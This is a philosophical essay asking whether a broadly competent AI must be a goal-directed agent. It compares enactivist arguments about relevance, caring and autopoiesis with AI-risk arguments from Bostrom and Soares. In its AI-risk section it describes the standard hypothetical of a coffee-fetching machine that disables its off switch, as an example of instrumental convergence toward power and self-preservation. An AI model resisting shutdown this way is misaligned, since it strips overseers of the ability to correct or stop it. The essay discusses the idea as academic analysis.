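# Must a broadly competent AI be an agent? The enactivist argument and the AI-risk argument compared

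## What do the two sides claim?

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a machine could cope with almost any problem without being an agent, that is, without pursuing goals. Two groups hold that it could not. Enactivists, who explain the mind by starting from living organisms, think that a system with nothing at stake could never tell which facts about a situation matter. Many AI-risk theorists, who study how advanced AI could harm humanity, think that a system able to carry out long and difficult projects must steer towards outcomes much as an agent does. The two groups have different training, seldom cite one another, and expect very different things of machines.

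General competence is the ability to handle a wide and open range of problems, including unfamiliar ones. A chess program does not have it, however well it plays. The entailment claim is that any system with general competence must be an agent with goals. This is a conditional, so it leaves open whether anyone will ever build a generally competent machine and whether any machine is an agent today. It rules out only a system that can do nearly anything but has no goals, which is roughly what people hope for when they speak of AI as a mere tool. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the issue in *Superintelligence* (2014), one of the founding books on AI risk. In *The Value Alignment Problem*, Bruiger (2021) took up as a key question whether there could be a general intelligence that is not an agent.

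### Enactivism and phenomenology

Enactivism is an approach in cognitive science that treats thinking as something a living body does in dealing with its surroundings, and not primarily as computation on an inner model of them. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the term in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). *Measuring the Machine* (2026) traces the approach back to phenomenology and to second-order cybernetics, a study of self-regulating systems that includes the observer in the system. Enactivism's central concept is autopoiesis, a living system's continual production of its own parts. A cell makes proteins and fats that form its membrane and inner machinery, which in turn maintain the conditions the cell needs to make more. If this production stops, the cell dies, a condition enactivists call precariousness. They derive value from precariousness, because some things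 around a cell that can fail are good for it and others are bad. A bacterium that swims towards food and away from poison is already treating its surroundings as good or bad for it, which enactivists call sense-making.

Enactivists differ over how much of this a machine could share. According to *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), those who stay closest to the biology tie autonomy to metabolism and tend to think current artificial systems cannot have it, while "soft" enactivists would accept a synthetic form of self-maintenance. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, discuss an enactivist proposal to design artificial agents around self-sustaining patterns of sensing and movement. Its proponents regard machine agency as difficult to design but not impossible.

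Phenomenology is the older, philosophical tradition. Edmund Husserl, Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty sought to describe experience as it appears to the person having it. On their account, people see a chair as something to sit on and hear a ringing phone as something to answer, and they barely notice most of the rest. They don't first take in neutral facts and then work out which ones matter. Enactivists took from this the idea that relevance is part of perception from the start, and Cannon names Merleau-Ponty's work as a direct inspiration in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*. In 1972 Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who drew on Heidegger, used the same observation to criticize AI research. He focused on the relevance problem, which is how to pick out, from indefinitely many facts, the few that bear on the situation. A being with its own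 concern, to which things matter for its own sake, seems to have an answer that a program lacks. The further claim that only a living thing can care comes mainly from enactivists.

Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, gives the entailment claim in its biological form. Jaeger, of the philosophy department at the University of Vienna, argues that only self-producing systems have goals of their own, and that "without agency no true general intelligence" is possible. By general intelligence he means at least seven abilities:

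- reasoning
- problem solving
- learning
- using common sense
- setting and adjusting one's own goals
- dealing with ambiguous or ill-defined situations
- finding new ways to represent what one knows

He thinks that researchers can formalise only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning, and that algorithms cannot deal with the rest.

Part of Jaeger's conclusion follows from the list alone. The list includes goal-setting, so anything that cannot set its own goals lacks general intelligence by definition. So far, this need not trouble a reader who would be content with a machine that did everything else on the list. For ill-defined situations, Jaeger offers an argument as well as a definition. He holds that a system must find out what matters in such a situation before it can state the problem, and that nothing matters to a thing that is not alive.

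### AI-risk theory

AI-risk theory is about the possibility that advanced AI will wipe out humanity or take control of the future from it, and how to prevent that. AI-risk theorists mostly think of intelligence as skill at reaching goals. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some seventy definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition, which Cannon says is often cited, already includes an agent.

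Much of the argument that AI is dangerous rests on two theses. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might aim only to make paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, which are goals that help them achieve something else. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine whose task is to fetch coffee. It will fail if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish a version of the thesis strong enough to show that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's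 existence.

Both theses are about machines that have goals. Someone could accept them and still propose building competent machines without goals. The risk theorist answers that proposal with the entailment claim.

Nate Soares defended the reply in 2023. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation devoted to AI risk, and later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky. By 2023, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had impressed many people while showing little sign of wanting anything, and some observers asked when those who had predicted agents would change their minds. Soares answered that the models were also poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that this weakness and their lack of wants were more or less the same fact. He argued that unexpected events keep disrupting plans,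 so anything that reaches a distant target has to keep adjusting its course towards it.

In Soares's usage, a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Such a system is goal-directed whether or not it feels anything, and he made no claim about what goes on inside it. He thought it close to a tautology that a machine good at long tasks has wants in this sense, though he allowed that a machine without them might be extremely surprising rather than contradictory. Soares and Jaeger both come close to making the entailment claim true by definition, but they start from different definitions.

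### One conditional, two inferences

Jaeger uses the claim to argue that machines will stay limited:

1. Any system with general competence is an agent with goals.
2. Algorithms are not agents, because people supply their goals from outside.
3. Therefore algorithms will not have general competence.

Risk theorists use it to argue that machines will become dangerous:

1. Any system with general competence is an agent with goals.
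2. Developers are making machines more and more generally competent, and will probably continue until the machines have general competence in full.
3. Therefore those machines will be agents with goals.

Both inferences are valid. Jaeger denies the "then" part of the conditional and concludes that the "if" part is false (modus tollens). The risk theorist affirms the "if" part and concludes that the "then" part is true (modus ponens). Soares's version has the same form but is a matter of degree, since he expects wanting to grow as performance on long tasks improves. Formally, the two sides disagree only about the second premise, but the disagreement matters a great deal in practice. Jaeger considers an unaligned, autonomous general intelligence extremely unlikely and would rather people focus on the harm that narrow AI does to human behaviour. Soares concluded that nobody should build powerful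 machines of this kind before learning how to give them the right targets.

Each side can also defend the claim that a broadly competent AI must be an agent when a machine seems to be a counterexample. Suppose a program handles a very wide range of problems and shows no goals of its own. Jaeger can call its competence mimicry, a word he uses in his title, while granting that algorithms outperform humans at many well-defined tasks. Soares can answer that the program has not yet managed the really long tasks. Either answer may be correct in a given case, but a defender who can always give it, whatever the machine does, is no longer making a claim about machines. Each side should therefore say what performance would count as real broad competence.

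In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) rejects the claim both sides share, that a broadly competent AI must be an agent. He starts from much the same biology as Jaeger. Organisms have goals because they must keep producing themselves, whereas a language model has no such need and gets its goals from users' prompts. Yet Heylighen credits language models with remarkable intelligence, and he thinks they avoid the relevance problem because human writing has given them a sense of what people find relevant. If he is right, broadly competent systems without goals of their own already exist, which would refute Jaeger's first premise but not his second.

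An agent need not be generally competent; Jaeger counts even a bacterium as one. *Modelling the Threat from AI* draws on this point to warn that the nearer danger is biological-style agency appearing in digital systems that are not especially intelligent. Someone who accepts that warning can worry about AI without taking a position on whether a broadly competent AI must be an agent.

### Why compare them?

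When people who start from different premises reach the same claim, their agreement is some evidence for it, but how much depends on whether they reached it independently. For illustration, suppose a reader initially thinks the entailment claim is as likely to be true as false, and that careful people in either tradition are twice as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. One tradition's endorsement then moves the reader's odds from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67 per cent. An independent endorsement from the other tradition doubles the odds again, to 4:1 or 80 per cent, but an endorsement borrowed from the first would add nothing.

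If "agent" means different things in the two arguments, they support different claims, even if they are independent. Each claim then has only one endorsement, and the odds on each stay at 2:1. Heylighen's example of language models shows how easily this could happen. The models have no goals of their own, so for Jaeger they are not agents. But a model that takes a goal from a prompt and keeps working towards it despite repeated obstacles might well count as wanting the outcome in Soares's sense. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) uses separate words, "agentic" for AI systems inspired by agency and "agential" for fully autonomous, self-producing systems, which so far are all biological.

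Risk theorists have already had a similar dispute over the word "intelligence". Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that one premise of the standard risk argument is about general intelligence while another, the orthogonality thesis, is only about skill at finding means to given ends, so the two premises cannot be combined. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) replies that skill at finding means is enough for both premises. A defender of the entailment claim who wanted to count both traditions as support would similarly need a single sense of "agent" in which both arguments succeed.

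Very little has been written comparing the two traditions, and most of it is about how to make AI safe rather than whether competence requires agency. Cannon comes closest to a direct comparison. He observes that for risk theorists the problem defines what is relevant, while for enactivists the being does, so that "the arrow points in opposite directions". He proposes building AI to be as similar to human beings as possible, in the hope that it would then find the same things relevant. Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, argues that fully general intelligence will need a body, and that machines with bodies will come to share the foundations of human morality. Like the risk theorists, he reasons forwards from competence, but he concludes that pessimists overstate the danger.

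A post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, titled *Autopoietic systems and difficulty of AGI alignment*, uses the biologists' term to distinguish the systems that are hard to align. It says that cognitive systems that are not autopoietic are, in an important sense, "just another technology". Bruiger makes a similar division, but he thinks that risk theorists have misdescribed the hard cases. He writes that the only known true agents are organisms, and that an organism's one final goal is its own existence, not a means to some other goal. Russell's machine stops people from switching it off so that it can fetch the coffee, whereas an agent in Bruiger's sense would treat fetching the coffee as a request that it might or might not honour.

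## Why would telling what is relevant require caring?

A machine that fetches coffee has to account for the coffee moving with the cup, but it can assume that the cup's colour won't change on the way. People know such things without noticing, but AI researchers had to notice them because their early programs contained only the information someone had written into them. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted to build AI on formal logic, named one of the resulting difficulties the frame problem. The argument that telling what is relevant requires caring rests on a broader version of this problem.

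### From frame axioms to the relevance problem

McCarthy and Hayes wanted programs to plan by deduction. A programmer would describe a situation in a set of axioms, add general statements about what each kind of action does, and let the program deduce what would be true after an action. But the program cannot deduce that something stays the same unless the axioms imply it. If a robot moves a blue block onto a table, the definition of moving does not imply that the block is still blue. The programmer has to add a "frame axiom" to that effect, then another for picking up a blue thing, and another for giving it to someone. A single axiom that blue things stay blue would be false, since the robot may one day paint something red. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 features, the program could need around 100,000 axioms, mostly about things that do not change.

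One early remedy was to have the program assume that an action changes only what its definition mentions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), applied this to the example of a midnight snack. If the definition of carrying a plate mentions only the plate, the program will conclude that the turkey on it has stayed in the kitchen. Logicians have since found better ways to express the idea that most things stay as they are, and this narrow problem no longer looks like a serious obstacle.

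Dennett thought a deeper problem lay behind it, which he explained with a story about three robots. The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this but had not worked out that the bomb would come along. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off while it is still working on a proof about how often the wheels will turn. The designers give the third robot, R2D1, a method for labelling each implication as relevant or irrelevant. The bomb goes off again while R2D1 sits outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of things to ignore.

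R2D1 could have labelled every implication correctly and still failed, because it had to consider each one before dismissing it. It needed to ignore nearly everything without considering it first. Marvin Minsky, another of AI's founders, saw the same problem in any system that works by deduction. A new axiom can only add to what such a system can prove, so axioms about relevance leave all the useless theorems in place and add others about their uselessness.

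Better knowledge wouldn't have saved the robots either. Dennett imagines an R1D1 that knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect, such as 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to find the second number among all the others before the bomb goes off. Dennett concluded that the frame problem differs from the old problem of induction, which is about what to believe on the basis of past experience, because a robot could believe all the right things and still fail to bring the right belief to mind.

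Other philosophers have described the relevance problem in similar terms. Jerry Fodor asked in 1983 how a robot's program determines which beliefs to re-evaluate once the robot has started to act (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*). Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the difficulty as explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to relevance when relevance depends on context. Dennett thought that AI deserved credit for discovering the problem, and that anyone who wants to explain human thought faces it too.

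### The regress of rules

Suppose R2D1's designers give up on labels and write the rule "ignore colour when moving things". The rule would have worked in Dennett's room, but it would fail if the wagon had wet paint on it, or if the colours of the bomb's wires showed which one to cut. The designers could change the rule to "ignore colour unless it matters to the task", but the robot must already be able to tell when colour matters to follow it, and the rule was supposed to do that for the robot. They could instead write a second rule listing when the first applies, but the second rule will have exceptions too, and the robot will need a third rule to recognise those.

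McCarthy used a well-known puzzle to show how many exceptions there can be. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines someone who suggests walking to a bridge. Told that there is no bridge, he suggests a helicopter. When he hears the solution, he objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it. Ordinary solvers assume that everything else is normal instead of ruling out the bridge, the leak and the monster one by one. They could not list everything this assumption covers and, as Dennett points out, someone who could would not need it.

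Minsky and Roger Schank hoped to avoid the problem by giving programs stereotypes of situations, which Minsky called frames and Schank called scripts. A restaurant script would include a menu and a bill but not the wallpaper, so a program using it would ignore the wallpaper. Dennett granted that such programs often do well when events fit the stereotype, but said that when they don't, the programs tend to blunder on, as an insect repeats a fixed routine that has stopped working. Dreyfus thought the approach could not work even in principle. In "Why Heideggerian AI Failed" (2007), he recalled his objection that a program would need a frame to recognise which frame was relevant, then another to recognise that one, and so on.

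The regress shows that if applying a rule always takes another judgement of relevance, not every judgement of relevance can consist in applying a rule. Since people can tell what is relevant, they must at some point do it without a rule. But the regress doesn't show how they do it. They might do it by caring, or they might rely on a trained habit that involves no caring.

### Dreyfus on needs and projects

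In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus answered that needs and projects organise a situation before any reasoning begins. When a hungry person walks into a kitchen, the fridge stands out to her. If she had come in to put out a fire, the tap would have stood out instead. She never starts with neutral facts, so she needs no rule for sorting them, and the regress cannot start. The kind of program Dreyfus was criticising does start with neutral facts, so its programmers have to use rules to restore the significance of those facts. Wheeler reports that Dreyfus traced the frame problem partly to the assumption that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour.

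Dreyfus also had some evidence from the record of AI research. In a chapter of the book, *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, he observed that computers were very good at logic and artificial languages, which people had once thought uniquely human, but bad at abilities that humans share with animals, such as recognising patterns. He suggested that detached reasoning might depend on these more basic abilities, in which case researchers should have started with them. This evidence is weaker now, because computers have since become very good at recognising patterns without acquiring needs.

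By 2007 Dreyfus thought that researchers who had tried to build machines on Heidegger's ideas had failed as well. He wrote that a program would need a model of a body much like a human one, with human needs, pleasures, pains and a cultural background, for things to be significant to it as they are to people. These are demanding conditions for sharing the human sense of what matters, but it doesn't follow that a machine must meet them to identify the facts that bear on a particular job.

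Dennett had a more general complaint about philosophers who work by describing experience. He compared them to someone who explains how a magician saws a lady in half by saying that the magician only makes it look that way, and who, when asked how he does that, replies that it is not their department. A hungry person may see the fridge as the place where the food is, but that is what needs explaining. Something in her nervous system drew her attention to the fridge and not to the wallpaper, and saying that food matters to her doesn't explain how. Dreyfus accepted that there had to be a mechanism, and he looked for one in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who held that an animal's brain responds to a smell according to what that smell has meant for the animal.

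### Haugeland on giving a damn

John Haugeland, a philosopher who had studied under Dreyfus, argued from language, and specifically from what a reader has to bring to a text. In "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), he wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, takes this remark as the key to Haugeland's whole position. Haugeland began with three more modest requirements before turning to caring.

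A reader must interpret each piece of behaviour in light of the rest. Whether a chess move is sensible, for example, depends on the moves before it. A reader also needs common sense. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", "it" could grammatically be the raincoat or the bathtub, but readers take it to be the raincoat because they know what people do with wet coats. Finally, a reader must keep track of a whole situation. Haugeland's example is a story about a man called Khoja, who sees the moon in a well and throws in a hook to rescue it. The hook catches on a rock and then comes loose, so Khoja falls on his back, sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. The reader has to notice Khoja's mistake, because the story doesn't mention it.

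Haugeland thought that computers fail the last requirement. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on the essay, retells his story of a friend whose pet rat was frightened by a dog and ran up the leg of her jeans. She couldn't move without crushing it, so she "sheepishly" let the jeans down in public. German has several words for "sheepish", some suggesting stupidity and others bashfulness, and a translator can choose correctly only by seeing that the woman was embarrassed. Haugeland held that embarrassment makes sense only to a being that has a sense of itself which it cares about and which events can damage. He made the same point with Aesop's fable of a snake that kills a farmer's son and loses its tail to the farmer in return. The farmer later proposes that they forget the matter and be friends. Haugeland thought that only a reader with something to lose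 could see why the snake refuses, saying that neither of them will ever forget.

He also rejected the suggestion that AI could master ordinary language first and leave literature for later, because everyday talk may be as full of pride, shame and loss. If so, a machine that lacked a sense of self would get ordinary conversations wrong too.

The translation example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Haugeland drew. To choose the right German word, the translator has to recognise that the woman was embarrassed. Haugeland concluded that the translator must be capable of embarrassment, but a translator who had never felt any might have learned from thousands of other stories that people who undress in public usually feel bashful and not stupid. Haugeland could reply that this translator would sooner or later choose wrongly, or that it would not really understand the word it had chosen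 correctly. The second reply is a claim about what understanding is, so only the first, which predicts performance, bears on whether a system without concern could have general competence.

### Relevance realization

Neither Dreyfus's hungry cook nor Haugeland's embarrassed friend shows how a system comes to attend to the right things. In *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012) treat this as a problem that runs through all of cognitive science. They call the process relevance realization and propose to explain it without defining relevance.

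According to a listener's notes on *Ep. 30* of John Vervaeke's lecture series *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, Vervaeke argues that there cannot be a scientific theory of relevance, because science generalises over things of the same kind and relevant things are not of one kind. Chemists can study some gold and draw conclusions about all gold. But the colour of a wire, a noise in the street and a friend's silence may each be relevant sometimes, and they have nothing else in common. The 2012 paper compares relevance to biological fitness. Thick fur makes an animal fitter in the Arctic and less fit in the desert, and no trait makes it fit everywhere. Biologists don't need a list of traits that always make animals fit, because they have a theory of natural selection, the process that produces fitness in each environment.

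For relevance, the corresponding process continually balances constraints that pull in opposite directions. Notes on *Ep. 31* of the lectures give the main pair as efficiency and resilience. A system is efficient if it uses the same few general-purpose functions for everything. It is more resilient if it also has special-purpose functions, which are idle most of the time but can handle problems that the general ones cannot. Summarising data involves a similar choice. A straight line drawn through scattered points captures the trend and discards the detail, which usually helps unless the detail matters. A later paper, *Rationality and Relevance Realization*, relates this to a familiar dilemma in statistics, in which a model that is too simple misses real patterns and one that is too flexible finds patterns in noise. No setting is best for every environment, so the system has to keep adjusting.

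This is a way to avoid the regress, because no part of the system has to identify what is relevant. Similarly, one set of nerves speeds up the heart and another slows it down, and the resulting rate suits the body's current needs although neither set has information about the right rate. What a system attends to could also result from opposed pressures, with no rule for picking out the relevant facts.

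It is less clear that this kind of balancing requires caring. The system needs some standard by which one balance works better than another. For an animal, staying alive may provide it, but a score chosen by an engineer would also be a standard. According to the lecture notes, people building AI already use some of these strategies. Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) discusses another mechanism, proposed by Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars, in which many specialised processes run side by side and compete to broadcast their results to the rest. Each process checks only whether the current broadcast bears on its own speciality, so nothing has to search through everything the system knows. Like balancing, this mechanism is a way to organise the search, and it does not require that anything be at stake for the system.

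Dennett's robots support the same point from the opposite direction. R1's only task is to fend for itself, and it enters the room because it needs the battery. All three robots therefore have survival as their end, and all three fail. A phenomenologist will say that the designers wrote this end into the robots and that nothing mattered to them. Perhaps so, but people who care very much about staying alive also sometimes overlook dangers like the bomb on the wagon. Caring might be necessary for telling what is relevant, but it can't be enough.

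### From relevance to caring

The philosophers and biologists who think caring is necessary do not all argue for it in the same way, but most of what they say fits the following argument:

1. A system with general competence can tell which facts are relevant in a wide and open range of situations, including unfamiliar ones.
2. It cannot do this by explicit rules alone, because of the regress.
3. A fact is relevant only relative to some end, which it helps or hinders.
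4. So a system with general competence must sort facts by reference to some end.
5. That end must be the system's own.
6. A system that has ends of its own has its own concern, which is to say that it cares.
7. So a system with general competence must care.

The third premise is plausible. The bomb on the wagon is relevant to someone who wants the battery in one piece, but would be irrelevant to someone who was only counting wheels. The fourth step follows from the first and third, and is of some interest in itself because it means that a competent system must be organised around some end. The fifth step is the weak one, because showing that relevance depends on an end does not show whose end it has to be.

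Jaeger, Riedl, Vervaeke and colleagues (2024) take this step explicitly in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, arguing that if nothing is good or bad in your world, "you cannot realize what is relevant for you". As it stands, this is close to a truism, because what is relevant for you depends on what you want. A being with no wants has nothing that is relevant for it, but it might still be able to tell what is relevant for somebody else.

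A woman asks a software assistant that only screens hotels to find one for her mother, who uses a wheelchair. It reads two hundred listings and reports the ones with steps at the entrance or a narrow bathroom door, but leaves out the colour of the lobby and the chef's awards. Her choice of hotel makes nothing better or worse for the assistant. It has sorted the facts by their relevance to an end, as the fourth step requires, but that end is the two women's. If an assistant could do as well across a wide and open range of requests, the fifth step would be false.

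The phenomenologist can reply that the woman has stated only a small part of what she wants. Her mother may hate being fussed over, in which case a hotel whose staff offer to carry her up the steps would be worse than one that is plainly inaccessible. Nobody could write down all such concerns in advance, and a list of them would need further instructions about which concerns take priority, so the regress returns, this time about ends. A friend would not need a list, because she knows from her own life what it is like to be a burden.

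This reply shows that the assistant needs a good sense of what people care about. But having an accurate sense of someone's concerns is different from sharing them, and the assistant's sense need not be a list, just as the friend's isn't. Heylighen thinks language models have acquired this sense from human writing, and how well they have done so is a question about their performance. The friend draws on her own feelings, which shows that caring is one way to judge what matters to someone else. Human examples can't show that it is the only way, because every human who is good at judging this also has concerns of their own.

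Jaeger and colleagues reply instead that the assistant never faces the relevance problem. They distinguish the "large world" that organisms live in, where problems are ill-defined, from the "small world" of an algorithm, where someone has already defined them. An algorithm can solve only problems that its rules already encode, "explicitly or implicitly". On this view, the hotel search succeeds because people had already sorted the relevant from the irrelevant when they wrote about hotels and wheelchairs and built the software.

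They may well be right about where the assistant's ability comes from. But that would only show that somebody has to care at some stage, while the entailment claim is about the system itself. They also concede a good deal by using the word "implicitly". If a program can implicitly encode whatever a vast body of human writing contains, its small world could be large enough for nearly anything a person might ask of it.

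The reply has force for situations that nobody has sorted in advance, and general competence includes unfamiliar problems. A new kind of door is an easy test, because the assistant can compare its width with that of a wheelchair. It is harder when the goal itself should change. Suppose that halfway through the booking an email arrives to say that the mother is in hospital. A person would drop the hotel search at once. The assistant will do so only if it tracks the daughter's wider concerns and not just the task she set. If phenomenologists are right that judging relevance depends on concern, systems without concern should do worst in cases like this one, where they have to notice that a goal is no longer worth pursuing.

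Lemelin defends Haugeland without making any such prediction. He grants that language models now appear to meet Haugeland's first three requirements and often seem to match human understanding in function. He objects to treating caring as a fourth component that engineers could add to the other three. In his view, caring changes what the other abilities are, so a system without it is not reading, however good its answers. Haugeland likewise wrote that "only such a being can read", meaning one that cares about who it is.

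This kind of defence keeps the claim about understanding by giving up the claim about competence. The mother needs a hotel she can get into, and it doesn't matter to her whether the assistant found it by reading the listings or by doing something else. To support the entailment claim, a phenomenologist has to point to problems that a system without concern would fail to solve. Many enactivists believe that such problems exist and that only a living thing could solve them.

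## Does caring require a life that can be lost?

If one end of a drop of water contains more sugar than the other, a bacterium such as *E. coli* will drift towards the sugar. It swims in straight runs, tumbling after each one to face a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so its runs towards the sugar last longer than its runs away. The cell has no map of the water, and a biologist can describe the whole process as chemistry. Enactivists think it is also the simplest case of something mattering to a being, and that sugar matters to the bacterium because it will die if it doesn't eat. The argument from relevance depends on a system's ends being its own, and enactivists look here for a reason why they must be.

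### Jonas on metabolism and need

The philosopher Hans Jonas provided the starting point in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He compared a living thing with an engine. Fuel passes through an engine and leaves its parts as they were, but a bacterium builds its parts out of what it eats. Over time it replaces most of its matter while remaining the same bacterium. It therefore doesn't depend on any particular atoms, but it can never stop taking in new ones. Jonas called this combination "needful freedom". Unlike a stone, a bacterium continues to exist only because of what it does. Jonas concluded that a living thing has a concern for its own existence.

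He also thought people recognise this concern in other organisms because they know hunger and fear themselves. Gonçalves (2025), in *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad*, quotes his maxim that "life can only be known by life". The maxim won't persuade a reader who suspects people of projecting their own feelings onto bacteria. Need alone doesn't establish concern either, since a candle flame needs wax and oxygen to keep burning, and few people would say that wax matters to it.

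### Autopoiesis and intrinsic purpose

The bacterium differs from the flame in being autopoietic, or self-producing. Each of its parts, such as its enzymes and its membrane, helps to produce other parts and depends on others for its own production. Jaeger and other theorists call this organisational closure. A flame has no parts that both channel its burning and are rebuilt by it.

Varela and his teacher Humberto Maturana developed the concept of autopoiesis in the 1970s and at first treated it as pure mechanism. Biologists of the time often spoke of purposes in organisms but regarded them as a convenient fiction, a habit that goes back to Immanuel Kant. Kant observed that one part of a watch moves another but never produces it, and that the watch's purpose belongs to the watchmaker. The parts of an organism do produce one another, so the organism seems to have a purpose that no maker gave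 it. Many later readers concluded from Kant that this purpose exists only in the observer's mind.

*Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) argued that the purpose in living things is real. Weber and Varela held that a living thing establishes its own identity by producing itself, and that purpose comes with that identity. Varela had already reasoned in 1997 that a self-producing process separates itself from its surroundings, and that this creates a point of view from which the surroundings are good or bad for the process. Sugar molecules, for example, have a certain shape and can pass through a membrane whether or not anything is alive, but they are food only for an organism that can use them.

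Petrol, too, is fuel only in relation to an engine, and rust is bad for a car because somebody wants to drive it. But sugar is good for a bacterium even if nobody wants the bacterium to live. This difference is the best evidence that the bacterium's purpose is its own.

It is harder to show that a system cares about what is good for it. Water is good for a fern, but most people would not infer that the fern cares about water. Enactivists don't claim that a bacterium feels anything, and Jaeger and colleagues insist that it intends nothing and is unaware of what it does. To care in even the thinnest sense, a system must at least respond to the difference between what is good and bad for it, and self-production does not guarantee that it will.

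### Di Paolo on better and worse

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in an influential article, *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), that self-production alone can't explain why some conditions are better for an organism than others, because it is all or nothing. A well-fed bacterium and one that will starve within the hour are both producing themselves, so by this standard neither is better off. It also doesn't explain why swimming towards sugar is an improvement, since the cell is alive both before and after it moves.

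Di Paolo's remedy was a second condition, adaptivity. A system is adaptive if it can tell whether a change is moving it toward or away from the limit of what it can survive, and can act to slow or reverse the dangerous changes. Suppose a bacterium dies when its energy reserve falls to zero. Two bacteria each have a reserve of 10 units, but one is gaining a unit a minute and the other is losing one. Both are equally alive, but the second will die in ten minutes unless something changes. If it detects the decline and swims to where there is more food, it is adaptive. In the definition that Kiverstein and colleagues quote, the aim is to keep the system from reaching the limit "with an outward velocity".

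Adaptivity makes better and worse matters of degree, because the system can be nearer to the limit or further from it, and can move towards it quickly or slowly. Evan Thompson, Varela's co-author, accepted the amendment. Gonçalves reports that he held autopoiesis and adaptivity to be together necessary and sufficient for sense-making.

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery is low also seems adaptive. It monitors its charge and acts before the battery runs out. Enactivists will answer that the robot is not precarious. If its battery runs out, the robot sits undamaged until someone charges it, whereas an active bacterium that runs out of energy can no longer repair itself and falls apart.

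Di Paolo's two conditions therefore explain different things. Adaptivity explains how the bacterium tells better from worse, while precarious self-production is supposed to explain why conditions are better or worse for the bacterium itself rather than for an engineer. But the vacuum cleaner finds its dock without being precarious. If precariousness is necessary for general competence, it must make some difference to what a system can do, and the bacterium's swimming doesn't show such a difference.

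### Must the thing at risk be a life?

Jaeger and colleagues say that motivation ultimately comes from fragility and mortality, and that a system has no reason to act if it cannot perish "or at least suffer strain or damage". With that qualification, caring requires that a being can be harmed, but not that it can die. An immortal being that could be injured, or could lose its friends, would still have reasons to act.

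Mortal beings also care about things other than staying alive. A parent may run into a burning house for a child. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by evolution, since an organism that dies for its offspring or other relatives can still pass on the genes they share. He treats human suicide as a curious exception. He may be right about how caring began in mortal creatures, but that doesn't show that a being with a different history could not care.

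Some enactivists allow that caring may not require biological life. Di Paolo suggested in 2003 that engineers who could not build a robot with a metabolism might build one that acquires habits. Kiverstein and colleagues take up the idea, using smoking as one example. Each cigarette strengthens the pattern of nerves, muscles and surroundings that leads to the next, and the habit will die out if the smoker stops. A habit is self-sustaining and precarious, much like a metabolism, but it need not help its owner survive and may make survival less likely. A robot with habits would have something to lose, and could treat situations as good or bad according to whether they kept its habits going.

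If the proposal works, caring doesn't require a life in the biological sense, but it isn't obvious that it works. A footpath across a lawn also sustains itself, because people follow the worn grass and wear it down further. The path disappears if they stop, but nothing matters to it. Unlike the footpath, the robot would actively regulate what it does, but the vacuum cleaner does that too. Proponents have to explain why combining a self-sustaining pattern with regulation produces concern when neither does so alone. Enactivists who rely on metabolism have to answer the same question about the bacterium.

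### Jaeger's three differences

Jaeger thinks that organisms differ from algorithms in three ways:

- **Autopoiesis.** Organisms make themselves and so set their own goals. Programmers supply an algorithm's goals, along with the computing environment it runs in.
- **Embodiment.** Engineers design computers to keep software separate from hardware, so that one machine can run many programs. A cell has no such division.
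- **Large and small worlds.** This is the contrast between the ill-defined problems that organisms face and the ready-made ones that algorithms solve.

To support the first difference, Jaeger points out that an algorithm spends no energy on persisting. People can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it runs. But microbiologists keep bacteria frozen for years and then revive them, and a frozen bacterium does nothing to stay in existence either. The contrast therefore holds only for active bacteria, which must keep rebuilding themselves, while a running program relies on people to maintain the computer.

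Jaeger illustrates embodiment with a bacterium, whose genes carry the code for its enzymes, including some that read the genes. The enzymes fold into the right shape only in the chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains. The cell's code therefore helps produce the machinery that reads it. Putting a program in a robot doesn't reproduce this arrangement, because the program did not make the robot's sensors and motors.

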